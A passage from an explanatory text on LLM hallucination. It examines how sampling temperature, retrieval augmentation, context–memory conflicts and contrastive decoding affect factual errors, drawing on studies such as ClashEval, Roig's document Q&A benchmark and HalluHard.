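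The correct diagnosis, myxedema coma, appeared in the model's list of three in every run at T = 0. At T = 1, it moved up to first place in 9.2% of runs but dropped off the list in 17.2%.

Jarrett and colleagues recommend a low temperature for clinical uses that need accuracy and repeatability. Their statistical estimate of temperature's effect covers only the runs with examination findings, where the model's most probable answer was always right. Four cases are also too few to show how often a model's most probable answer is right in an emergency department.

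### One hundred questions

The overall effect of temperature depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each with one true answer and one plausible false answer. On 70 of them, it assigns the true answer a probability of 80%. On the other 30, its training prior favours the false answer, and it assigns the true answer a probability of 20%.

At T = 1, the model makes 14 errors from sampling on 70 questions (20%) and 24 prior-driven errors on the other 30 (80%), for a total of 38. At T = 0, it always gives its most probable answer, which eliminates the errors from sampling but makes it get all 30 of the other questions wrong.

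| Temperature | Sampling slips | Prior-driven errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Total errors fall by eight when the temperature is lowered from T = 1 to T = 0, but errors increase on the 30 questions where the prior favors a wrong answer. The model answers those questions correctly one time in five at T = 1 and never at T = 0, which a count of total errors doesn't show.

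If the model's most probable answer is true on 50 questions and false on another 50, the total is 50 errors at both temperatures. The model makes 10 slips and 40 prior-driven errors at T = 1, and 50 prior-driven errors at T = 0. If that answer is true on 30 questions and false on 70, the total rises from 62 to 70. When the model is equally confident on both kinds of question, lowering the temperature reduces the total exactly when its most probable answer is true more than half the time.

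The best justification for the advice is that this condition usually holds. On most ordinary questions, a good model's most probable answer is right, so always choosing it should reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it assigns 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. If it assigns 80% to one of two possible answers and 20% to the other, always choosing the more probable one is right 80% of the time. Sampling is right only when the sampled answer is the correct one, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the time. The advice is weakest for question sets on which the model is usually wrong, such as the letter counts that Llama 3 got right only 11.5% of the time.

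Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, and these differences can matter more than the share of questions where the model's favourite answer is right. In the 50/50 case, if the model gives the true answer 95% of the time where its favourite is right and 40% where its favourite is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the total from 32.5 errors to 50. The model gains 2.5 correct answers where its favourite is right but loses 20 where it is wrong. If the model is instead hesitant when right (60% on the true answer) and nearly certain when wrong (only 5% on the true answer), the total falls from 67.5 to 50. When a model is already nearly certain of a wrong answer, lowering the temperature can add few errors. The 33 models that answered "walk" ten times out of ten in the car-wash test would probably do the same at any ordinary setting.

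### Accuracy on questions the model already gets right

Some of the evidence that accuracy falls as temperature rises comes from studies whose design almost guaranteed that result. Fastowski and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama and Qwen, on three sets of general-knowledge questions without access to documents. For each model and question set, they collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could not rise. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and asked each question ten times at every step. Accuracy fell in all five models, in some cases by more than 60% for the smaller ones.

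The experiment used only questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct, so accuracy began at 100% and could only stay there or fall. This selection also removed questions that the model answered wrongly with high confidence, on which a higher temperature might have helped. The experiment measures how quickly sampling introduces errors as the temperature rises, but it can't show whether lowering the temperature reduces a model's errors overall.

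Fastowski and colleagues found that numbers held up best in all five models, and the names of people and groups held up worst. They suggest that longer answers leave more chances for error. If a name takes five tokens and the model gives each correct token a 90% probability at T = 1, the whole name comes out right 59% of the time. At T = 0.5, with only one alternative to each correct token, that rises to 94%. A low temperature is therefore particularly useful for names whose correct tokens are already the most likely but aren't sampled reliably.

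Fastowski and colleagues contrast their finding with an earlier result from Renze and Guven, who, by their account, reported in 2024 that varying the temperature from 0.0 to 1.6 had no significant effect on accuracy in problem solving. The two findings can both be true. On an unselected set of problems, gains on some questions can offset losses on others, but a set that contains only correct answers leaves no room for gains.

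### The largest test: questions about documents

Roig (2026) avoided this selection in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by scoring every question at every temperature. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The study used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered questions about a collection of documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting.

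A program filled a database with invented facts and then used templates to turn them into documents, so the right answer to every question was known in advance and the models could not have learned it in training. Some questions asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The right response to these questions is to say that the documents don't contain the answer, and Roig counts any specific answer as a fabrication. Such answers are mostly filled gaps, because neither the documents nor the model's training contains the fact.

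T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them (53%). Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

That conclusion is stronger than the count allows, because the count compares T = 0 with the best of three higher settings. If temperature made no difference and the four results varied independently at random, a higher setting would win about 68 of the 90 comparisons. Higher settings won only 48, and T = 0 won the other 42. The chance figure is rough, because neighbouring temperatures probably give similar results. The count shows that T = 0 is not always best, but it is no evidence that a typical higher setting beats T = 0.

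The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, a given model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, whereas the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. On HalluHard, a benchmark for hallucinations, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1.

The amount of text in the prompt mattered much more. The table gives fabrication rates at whichever temperature and hardware suited each model best, so rates in normal use would be higher. The medians are calculated from Roig's figures for individual models.

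| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% | 3.19% | 10.25% |
| Median fabrication rate | 25.8% | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Median for the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rates at the two shorter lengths but was not tested at the longest, where Qwen3 Next 80B had the lowest. The last row compares the same models at every length, and its median rises only between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Individual models varied widely. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose from 7.0% at the shortest length to 10.3% at the longest, while GLM 4.6's rose from 7.0% to 69.5%.

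Two models that find facts about equally well show why temperature has so little effect on this error. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten questions correctly when the documents contained the answer. When the answer was missing, GLM 4.5 Air made one up 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5% of the time, each at its best setting. Roig attributes such differences to training. A low temperature helps a model that already favours admitting ignorance, but it can't create that preference.

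Roig's firmest finding on temperature is that raising it usually reduces a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the maximum length. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so it cannot stop repeating itself once repetition becomes the most likely continuation. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14.1% of questions at T = 0 with 128,000 tokens, and the rate fell steadily to 2.1% at T = 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, it fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. Eight of the ten affected models that Roig lists improved with every increase in temperature. The problem was rare with short documents.

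Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. That is reasonable for long documents, where a low temperature can ruin more answers by causing endless loops than it corrects. The study doesn't cover commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and nobody has repeated it with another test method.

### When the false answer comes from the prompt

A low temperature reinforces whatever the model already favours, whether the preference comes from training or from the user. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested the case where it comes from the user. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a symptom or a disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six models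 answered under three conditions: default settings, a temperature of zero, and a warning added to the prompt. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It reduced the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o, the best of the six models. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

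These errors came from a falsehood in the prompt that the models relied on too heavily, as in the earlier Freedonia example, rather than from training priors. The result still illustrates how the two changes differ. A warning can change which response is most likely because it alters the input, but a lower temperature can't. If going along with an invented disease is already the most likely response, the model will do so every time at T = 0.

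A smaller experiment suggests that lowering the temperature and adding safeguards can work together. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements that were likely to make it add false experience. Without safeguards, it made 2.48 detected errors per résumé at T = 0 and 1.80 at T = 1. With safeguards, including explicit instructions and automatic checks, it made 0.12 at T = 0 and 0.24 at T = 1. Lowering the temperature therefore reduced errors only when the safeguards were in place.

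Indukuri and Agrawal warn against drawing strong conclusions from the error totals for runs without safeguards, because the number of errors varied widely between résumés. Most of those errors were cloud services from the wrong provider, and with the safeguards on, the software removed these before anyone counted them. Anachronisms give a fairer comparison, because a separate check detected them. In one, the model credited a bank analyst with using vector databases for semantic search in a job that ended in 2019, years before the technique became common.

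| Anachronisms in 25 résumés | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| With safeguards | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Temperature hardly mattered while the model was free to add whatever suited the advertisement. Once the instructions made an accurate rewrite the most likely output, more of the remaining errors may have come from sampling less likely words, and a low temperature can remove such errors. The difference between one error and four is too small to prove this, but it is what we would expect from the odds rule.

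### Opposite advice from the same formula

In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) list low-temperature sampling among the causes of hallucination. They argue that it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens whether or not they are true. In their example, a model writing a biography picks "doctor" for a person who was a lawyer, then builds a consistent but false life story around that choice.

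The mechanism is real, but Lamba and colleagues give no figures for the claim, and it applies to only half of the hundred-question example. Lowering the temperature prevents the false "doctor" biography when "lawyer" was the most likely word, but makes it more likely when "doctor" was. A false start can also distort the rest of an answer at any temperature.

Jarrett and colleagues advise the opposite, and each position is right for the kind of question its proponents consider. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) give a more general answer in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. They work at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, and they wanted a model to give the same diagnosis each time it received the same sensor data. They say a low temperature reduces variation between runs but can't prevent errors caused by missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.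 They therefore concentrated on improving the prompt and didn't treat a low temperature as a way to reduce hallucination.

Consistency has value of its own. A developer can find and fix an error more easily if it appears every time, and a doctor may reasonably object to software that gives different answers to two identical requests. But consistent answers can look more trustworthy than they are. Without the examination findings, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer on myxedema coma every time. A low temperature also removes some of the variation that several measures of uncertainty depend on.

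### Which models still offer the setting

Lowering the temperature is not a practical option for some recent commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at the default of 1.0. The guide warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks, because Google optimized the model's reasoning for the default. The warning about loops matches what Roig found in open-weight models.

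Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that this later model ignores any temperature a developer sets, and its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same behaviour. The guide suggests that developers who want more predictable output adjust the amount of reasoning or specify a fixed format for the answer. Google also tells developers to delete the temperature setting from their requests. The developer Vincent Schmalbach warns that old software keeps working and gives no sign that its temperature setting no longer has any effect. He adds that, according to Google's guide, future generations of its models will reject requests that include the setting.

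Anthropic made a similar change with Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings Opus 4.7 no longer supports and says it will be ignored. A post on a developer forum, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that any value other than the default now produces an error. Under either account, developers can't lower the temperature.

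The odds rule is also less reliable for reasoning models than for models that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and temperature affects each of them. As in the example of Oakland and San Diego, choosing the most likely token at every step may not lead to the answer that most lines of reasoning would reach. Jarrett and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, and Roig doesn't report separate temperature results for them.

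Developers who can't set the temperature can still reduce sampling slips by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Freeman and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which this kind of vote improved accuracy on reasoning problems. With enough samples, the most common answer will be the model's likeliest complete answer, which T = 0 doesn't always find. Like T = 0, though, voting gives a false answer if the training prior favours one. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose any temperature.

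## When a retrieved document outweighs what the model learned in training

Unlike a lower temperature, retrieval augmentation can change which answer a model rates most likely. When the retrieved text conflicts with the training prior, the model's answer may follow either one.

### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many days of leave they can carry over to next year.

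1. The software turns the question into a search query. It may use the question as it stands or have the model rewrite it, for instance as "annual leave carry-over limit".
2. It searches a collection of documents that the developers have already cut into passages. Some systems look for matching words. Others convert every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and look for the passages closest to the query.
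3. It ranks the passages by relevance and keeps the best few.
4. It pastes them into the prompt beside the question, usually with an instruction to base the answer on them.
5. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this longer prompt and writes the answer.

None of these steps changes the model's weights, so the passages add evidence but leave the training prior in place. Most experiments on conflicts between documents and memory skip the search and put a chosen passage straight into the prompt, so they test only the last step.

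### Filling a gap and overcoming a prior

In the earlier example of the obscure Portuguese engineer, the model might give Lisbon a probability of 30% and the true birthplace, Évora, 1%, with the other 69% spread thinly over many towns. A retrieved biography that favours Évora by 100 to 1 over every other town would raise Évora to about 50% and cut Lisbon to 15%, making Évora the most likely answer by a wide margin. If the model had given Lisbon the whole 99%, the same biography would have left the two towns almost equally likely.

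A retrieved document can greatly improve accuracy when the model knows nothing about the topic. *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, tested GPT-4o on 238 questions about news from March 2024, which its training did not cover. The model got 8.8% right unaided and 97.1% right with the correct text in the prompt.

Retrieval is less likely to help when the model's prior overrides the evidence, because that evidence is often already in the prompt. The car-wash question needs no further facts. A search for advice on travelling 50 metres may well return pages that recommend walking, which would strengthen the prior. Retrieval helps more when the model knows a decisive fact but fails to recall it. In TrapQA, nearly all the errors disappeared once the prompt included the scientists' full profiles.

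### ClashEval: passages altered by degrees

Retrieved text can also be wrong. Google's search summaries once included advice to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found a joke. ClashEval tests how models respond to wrong passages, using nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. Each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and the researchers made wrong versions by altering that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made a slight, a significant and a comical change to each name and place, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

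The first two columns of figures in the table show what six models did when only their own unaided answer was right, and the last column shows what they did when only the passage was right. The remaining answers matched neither source.

| Model | Followed the wrong passage | Kept its own right answer | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
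| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |

The models seldom held on to a wrong answer when a passage stated the right one outright. They were much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one in a passage. The researchers deliberately included far more wrong passages than a normal search would return, so these results are not error rates for ordinary use.

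Models switched to the passage's answer less often when they had given a higher probability to their own answer without the passage. The researchers measured this in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose token probabilities they could read. A rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the model's own answer lowered the switching rate by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of this effect, but the effect is modest. Even in the subject with the largest effect, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the switching rate by only 45 points.

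The further an altered answer in a retrieved passage was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. This means that models most readily adopt the errors that a reader is least likely to notice, such as a dose that is 20% too high but still looks normal.

GPT-4o followed a wrong passage 58% of the time, and adding four related passages to the prompt cut that rate to 38%. The added passages also made correct ones less useful, particularly for Claude Opus, whose accuracy with a correct passage fell from 93.9% to 84.3%.

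Wu and colleagues also tried generating one answer with the passage and another without it, then keeping whichever had the higher probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers written with a passage nearly always have high probabilities, so the researchers then ranked each answer by probability among answers produced the same way, and accuracy rose to 75.4%. Errors from trusting a wrong passage fell by about two thirds, but errors from distrusting a correct one quadrupled from a low level.

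### Conflict tests on newer models

Newer models still readily follow wrong documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence stating a wrong answer before each one. In a second condition, the model answered first and then saw the sentence. In a third, limited to 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The first figures for DeepSeek and Llama are averages over three equal groups of questions.

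| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

These figures do not show that models have become more likely to accept false text since ClashEval, because Jeripity Venkata counted all the questions, including the many that the models could not answer unaided, and left out deliberately absurd answers. But even on the best-known third of the questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the lone sentence 99% of the time, so they must often have given its answer instead of one they had learned in training.

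Both of ClashEval's patterns reappeared in some cases. When Claude had answered first, it changed its answer on 95% of the least-known facts and 72% of the best-known. Llama resisted some historically impossible sentences, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The last column suggests that an instruction can almost eliminate a commercial model's deference to a document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found instructions less reliable. They first established GPT-5.2's own answers, then gave it passages and told it to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. It kept its answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Many of these questions have more than one acceptable answer, so the scores measure whether the model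 kept its answer as instructed, not whether it was right.

GPT-5.2 also erred in the other direction. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them. These results may differ from Jeripity Venkata's because a full passage is more persuasive than one bare sentence, and because only Jeripity Venkata's prompt is known to have warned that the document might be wrong.

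*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any single figure for how far a model follows its documents. The study tested 31 open-weight models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models generally relied more on memory, but rewording the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Later training made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory but made the instruction-tuned Ministral models rely more on it.

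Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the prompt more, typically by 19 points. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to Jeripity Venkata, models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study that had only swapped a name in it, while models in another study followed fluent counter-evidence about 96% of the time.

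Fouilhé and colleagues caution that small models can look faithful to the prompt because they have learned no competing answer. GPT-2 never named a book's author correctly, even when the prompt contained no conflicting statement, so it had no memory of the author for a prompt to override.

### MemoReason: real and invented documents

Familiarity also affects how well a model uses a document that doesn't conflict with what it learned in training. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten invented versions of each article by replacing its names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep the details consistent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the casualty total. The questions required the same reasoning as before, but the model could not have seen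 the invented facts in training.

All nine models tested were less accurate on the invented articles, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the article, every model's accuracy fell further, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

The models rarely got those reasoning questions wrong by answering from memory of the real article. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched it, and the rate stayed about as low in four models when the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. In one invented article, a country was liberated in 1938 and its council formed in 1949. OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered that 9 years had passed between the two events instead of 11, which is an arithmetic error rather than a memory.

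Most of the gap therefore doesn't come from prior-driven errors in the strict sense. Familiar material seems to help a model reason about a document, though Tighidet and colleagues don't establish how. The practical drawback is small, but it affects documents the model has never seen, which are the ones people most need retrieval for.

Changing the temperature did not remove the gap. At temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the gap stayed at 2.9 points for Qwen3.5 27B and was 3.2, 3.4 and 3.5 points for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, differences small enough to be chance. Extra reasoning did not remove the gap either. GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high.

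### Context uptake

A developer may want to know whether a particular answer came from the document or from the prior. One way to find out is to run the model with the document and again without it. Context uptake is the difference between the two outputs. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, defines it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

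uptake = Σ p(y | document, question) × log [p(y | document, question) / p(y | question)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Uptake is zero if the document doesn't change their probabilities, and it grows as they change more. Bhatt argues that low uptake suggests the prior drove the answer, because the model would have given the same answer without the document.

That is true, but an answer the model would have given anyway may still be right. The table covers four invented cases, each with two possible answers, and uses natural logarithms.

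| Case | Answer given | Its probability without the document | With the document | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document confirms what the model knew | True | 95% | 99% | 0.02 |
| Model ignores a right document | False | 95% | 93% | 0.00 |
| Right document fills a gap | True | 5% | 90% | 2.38 |
| Wrong document replaces a right answer | False | 5% | 90% | 2.38 |

Uptake measures how much the document influenced the answer, not whether the answer is true. It can identify answers the document did not influence, which is useful when the document is supposed to be the only source. It can't show whether what the model learned in training is knowledge or prejudice, or whether the document is good or bad.

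Uptake can also be substantial when the prior still decides the answer. In the earlier example, evidence of 20 to 1 against a familiar answer cut its probability from 99% to 83%. The uptake is 0.33, but the familiar answer is still the most likely.

Bhatt tested uptake as one of several signals on 200 answers, half of them hallucinations. The combined score ranked a hallucination above a correct answer about 80% of the time, without training on labelled examples. This score does not measure how well uptake would do alone.

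### Contrastive decoding

The same two runs can also be used to change the answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, a form of contrastive decoding that favours the tokens whose probability rises most when the document is present:

q(y) ∝ p(y | document, question)^(1+a) / p(y | question)^a

Here q(y) is the new probability of token y, and ∝ means that the software divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. The setting a controls the strength of the adjustment, and at a = 0 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities.

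Suppose the true answer has a probability of 40% with the document and 5% without it, and a single false answer has the rest. At a = 1, the true answer scores 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.2 and the false one scores 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38. Dividing 3.2 by the sum of the two scores gives the true answer a probability of 89%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead would reduce its probability from 40% to 31%.

Writing the formula as odds shows why the two methods differ:

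new odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1+a)

Unlike temperature, contrastive decoding raises only the evidence to a higher power. At a = 1, it squares the evidence and leaves the prior unchanged. In the example with prior odds of 99 to 1 against the right answer, evidence of 20 to 1 becomes 400 to 1, so the final odds favor the right answer by about 4 to 1.

Shi and colleagues gave Meta's first LLaMA model a text saying that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model still answered that Argentina had won two. Contrastive decoding made the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA follow the prompt more often on MemoTrap, a test that asks for altered proverbs, such as "Better late than early". Its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Its score on NQ-Swap also rose, from 9.6% to 37.7%, but that test replaces the true answer in each document with a random name and counts the random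 name as correct, so a higher score means that the model accepted more false statements.

### When the document is wrong

The formula does not account for whether a document is true. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to Paris as the capital of France, and a document that names Lyon raises Lyon from 5% to 40%. Ordinary decoding at T = 0 would still answer Paris. Contrastive decoding at a = 1 would give Lyon 89%, by the same arithmetic as before.

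Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, identified which facts each of four models knew, then supplied right or wrong documents, with 400 questions for each combination. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the true answer, first with ordinary decoding at T = 0 and then with contrastive decoding at a = 1.

| Model | Only the document right | Only the memory right | Both right |
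|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% → 21.8% | 4.5% → 0.8% | 64.8% → 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% → 70.5% | 5.3% → 0.3% | 82.8% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 0.3% | 86.0% → 36.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% → 66.0% | 1.8% → 0.5% | 93.8% → 72.5% |

In the middle column, models using ordinary decoding already repeated the wrong answer from nearly every misleading document, so contrastive decoding could add few errors. All four models answered Paris without a document and Lyon when given the misleading one.

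The losses in the other two columns are more surprising, because there the document was right. They occur partly because the method also distorts the length of answers. Llama 3 copied a whole sentence about pyramids where the expected answer was "Sudan", and Qwen cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact matching counts both as failures, although Llama 3's sentence contains the right answer. A score that gives partial credit also fell, from 71 to 41 for Llama 3 when only the document was right.

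The results probably differ from Shi and colleagues' gains because the models differ. The early LLaMA gave documents too little weight, so amplifying their influence helped. A model that already follows its documents benefits less and can still show the side effects. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) likewise found that context-aware decoding did 13.6% worse than ordinary decoding on average when document and memory did not conflict. *CoCoA* (2025) attributes such losses to the fixed setting, which overcorrects when the two sources agree.

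A later method, AdaCAD, adjusts the strength at each token to how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This avoids much of the damage when they agree, but the difference is also large when a wrong document contradicts what the model correctly learned in training, and in that case AdaCAD still got at most 3.3% right. Jiang and colleagues therefore amplify the document only if the model is more certain with it, and otherwise move back towards the prior. Accuracy against wrong documents rose to between 16% and 33%. The models still failed most of the time, since a wrong document can also make a model confident. The method also needs token probabilities with and without the document, so it doesn't work with commercial services that return only text.

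Telling a model always to follow its document is right for summaries, which should report what the source says. For factual questions, it makes the answer no more accurate than the source. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a passage on toothache recommended sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil, and a model told to rely on the passage repeated both.

Always following the retrieved document can nevertheless be hard to beat. Suppose the document is right on 90 of 100 questions, and the model alone would be right on 60, independently of the document. Following the document every time gives 90 right answers, while choosing the right source whenever there is one would give 96. Only the document is right on 36 questions, and only the model's memory is right on 6. Departing from the rule therefore improves accuracy only if, when the two sources disagree, the model is more than six times as likely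 to reject a wrong document as a right one.

In ClashEval, excluding answers that matched neither source, that ratio ranged from about 4 for GPT-3.5 to 14 for Claude Opus. By this estimate, some independence would have helped Opus and hurt GPT-3.5, although the comical alterations made wrong passages easier to reject than they usually are. If 99 in 100 documents were right, the required ratio would be 66, far higher than any of the six models reached.

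The best policy therefore depends on the collection and the question. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but notes that nobody has tested this against people who plant false documents. This check also offers little protection on recent events, where the model has no knowledge to check against. A model that relied on its training for those events would lose most of what GPT-4o gained from retrieved text on the news questions.

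## How much retrieval reduces false statements in use

In the experiments on conflicting evidence, researchers chose the passage given to the model. In ordinary use, the passage comes from a search engine, which may return a related page that doesn't contain the answer, or nothing useful. How many false statements remain therefore depends on both the search results and how the model uses them.

### Good documents misused, and bad documents

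Call the retrieved documents good if they contain what the right answer requires. The share of false answers is then the sum of two parts:

error rate = (share of questions with good documents × error rate on those) + (share with bad or missing documents × error rate on those)

Suppose the search finds good documents for 80% of questions, and the model still gives false answers to 10% of those. For the other 20%, the documents are wrong, irrelevant or missing, and the model gives a false answer 60% of the time. Overall, the model answers 20% of questions falsely (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), and more than half of those false answers come from questions where the search failed. The table shows the effect of three separate improvements.

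| | From good documents | From bad or missing documents | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Search succeeds on 90% of questions | 9% | 6% | 15% |
| Model misuses good documents half as often | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Model errs half as often on bad documents | 8% | 6% | 14% |

The change in the last row only requires the model to report more often when its documents don't contain the answer, and doesn't require a better search.

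The first part of the sum includes errors where the model's training prior overrides the evidence, and the second includes most errors where the model fills a gap from that prior. Both parts also include errors unrelated to the prior. For example, a model can misread a table in a good document. It can also repeat a false statement from a bad one, as the models in ClashEval often did.

A 20% error rate is an improvement only if the model would have answered more than 20% of the questions wrongly without retrieval. If it would have been wrong on half of them, retrieval reduces errors by three-fifths, but if it would have been wrong on only 15%, retrieval increases them.

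### Short questions with one answer

Web search nearly eliminates errors on questions that can be answered from a single page. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI published in 2024, consists of short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer that should not change over time. GPT-4o answered about 38% of them correctly without search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that with web search, a version of GPT-4o reached 90% and GPT-5-thinking 95.1%. About 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are faulty, so there is little room left to improve.

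Both parts of the sum are small here because the search usually finds a page that states the answer, and the model only has to copy a name or a date. Most of the errors that search removes are presumably guesses that filled gaps in what the model had learned, since the questions ask for isolated facts that a model has either memorized or not.

Longer answers can also be accurate when the subject is well documented. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, models in the GPT-5 family have a hallucination rate of around 1% even without browsing. Fan and colleagues concluded that such tests had become too easy to show how much retrieval helps, so they built a harder one.

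### What HalluHard measures

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A typical research question is how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with patients whose outcomes are unknown. After each of the first two answers, a second language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation has three turns. For the law, research and medical questions, the tested model's prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

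An automatic judge then checks the claims in several steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims, each with its citation, from the answer.
2. For each claim, the judge searches the web up to five times, refining its query until it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDF files, and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether that source fully supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

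The fourth step catches an error that a check on the citation alone would miss. For example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper to claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

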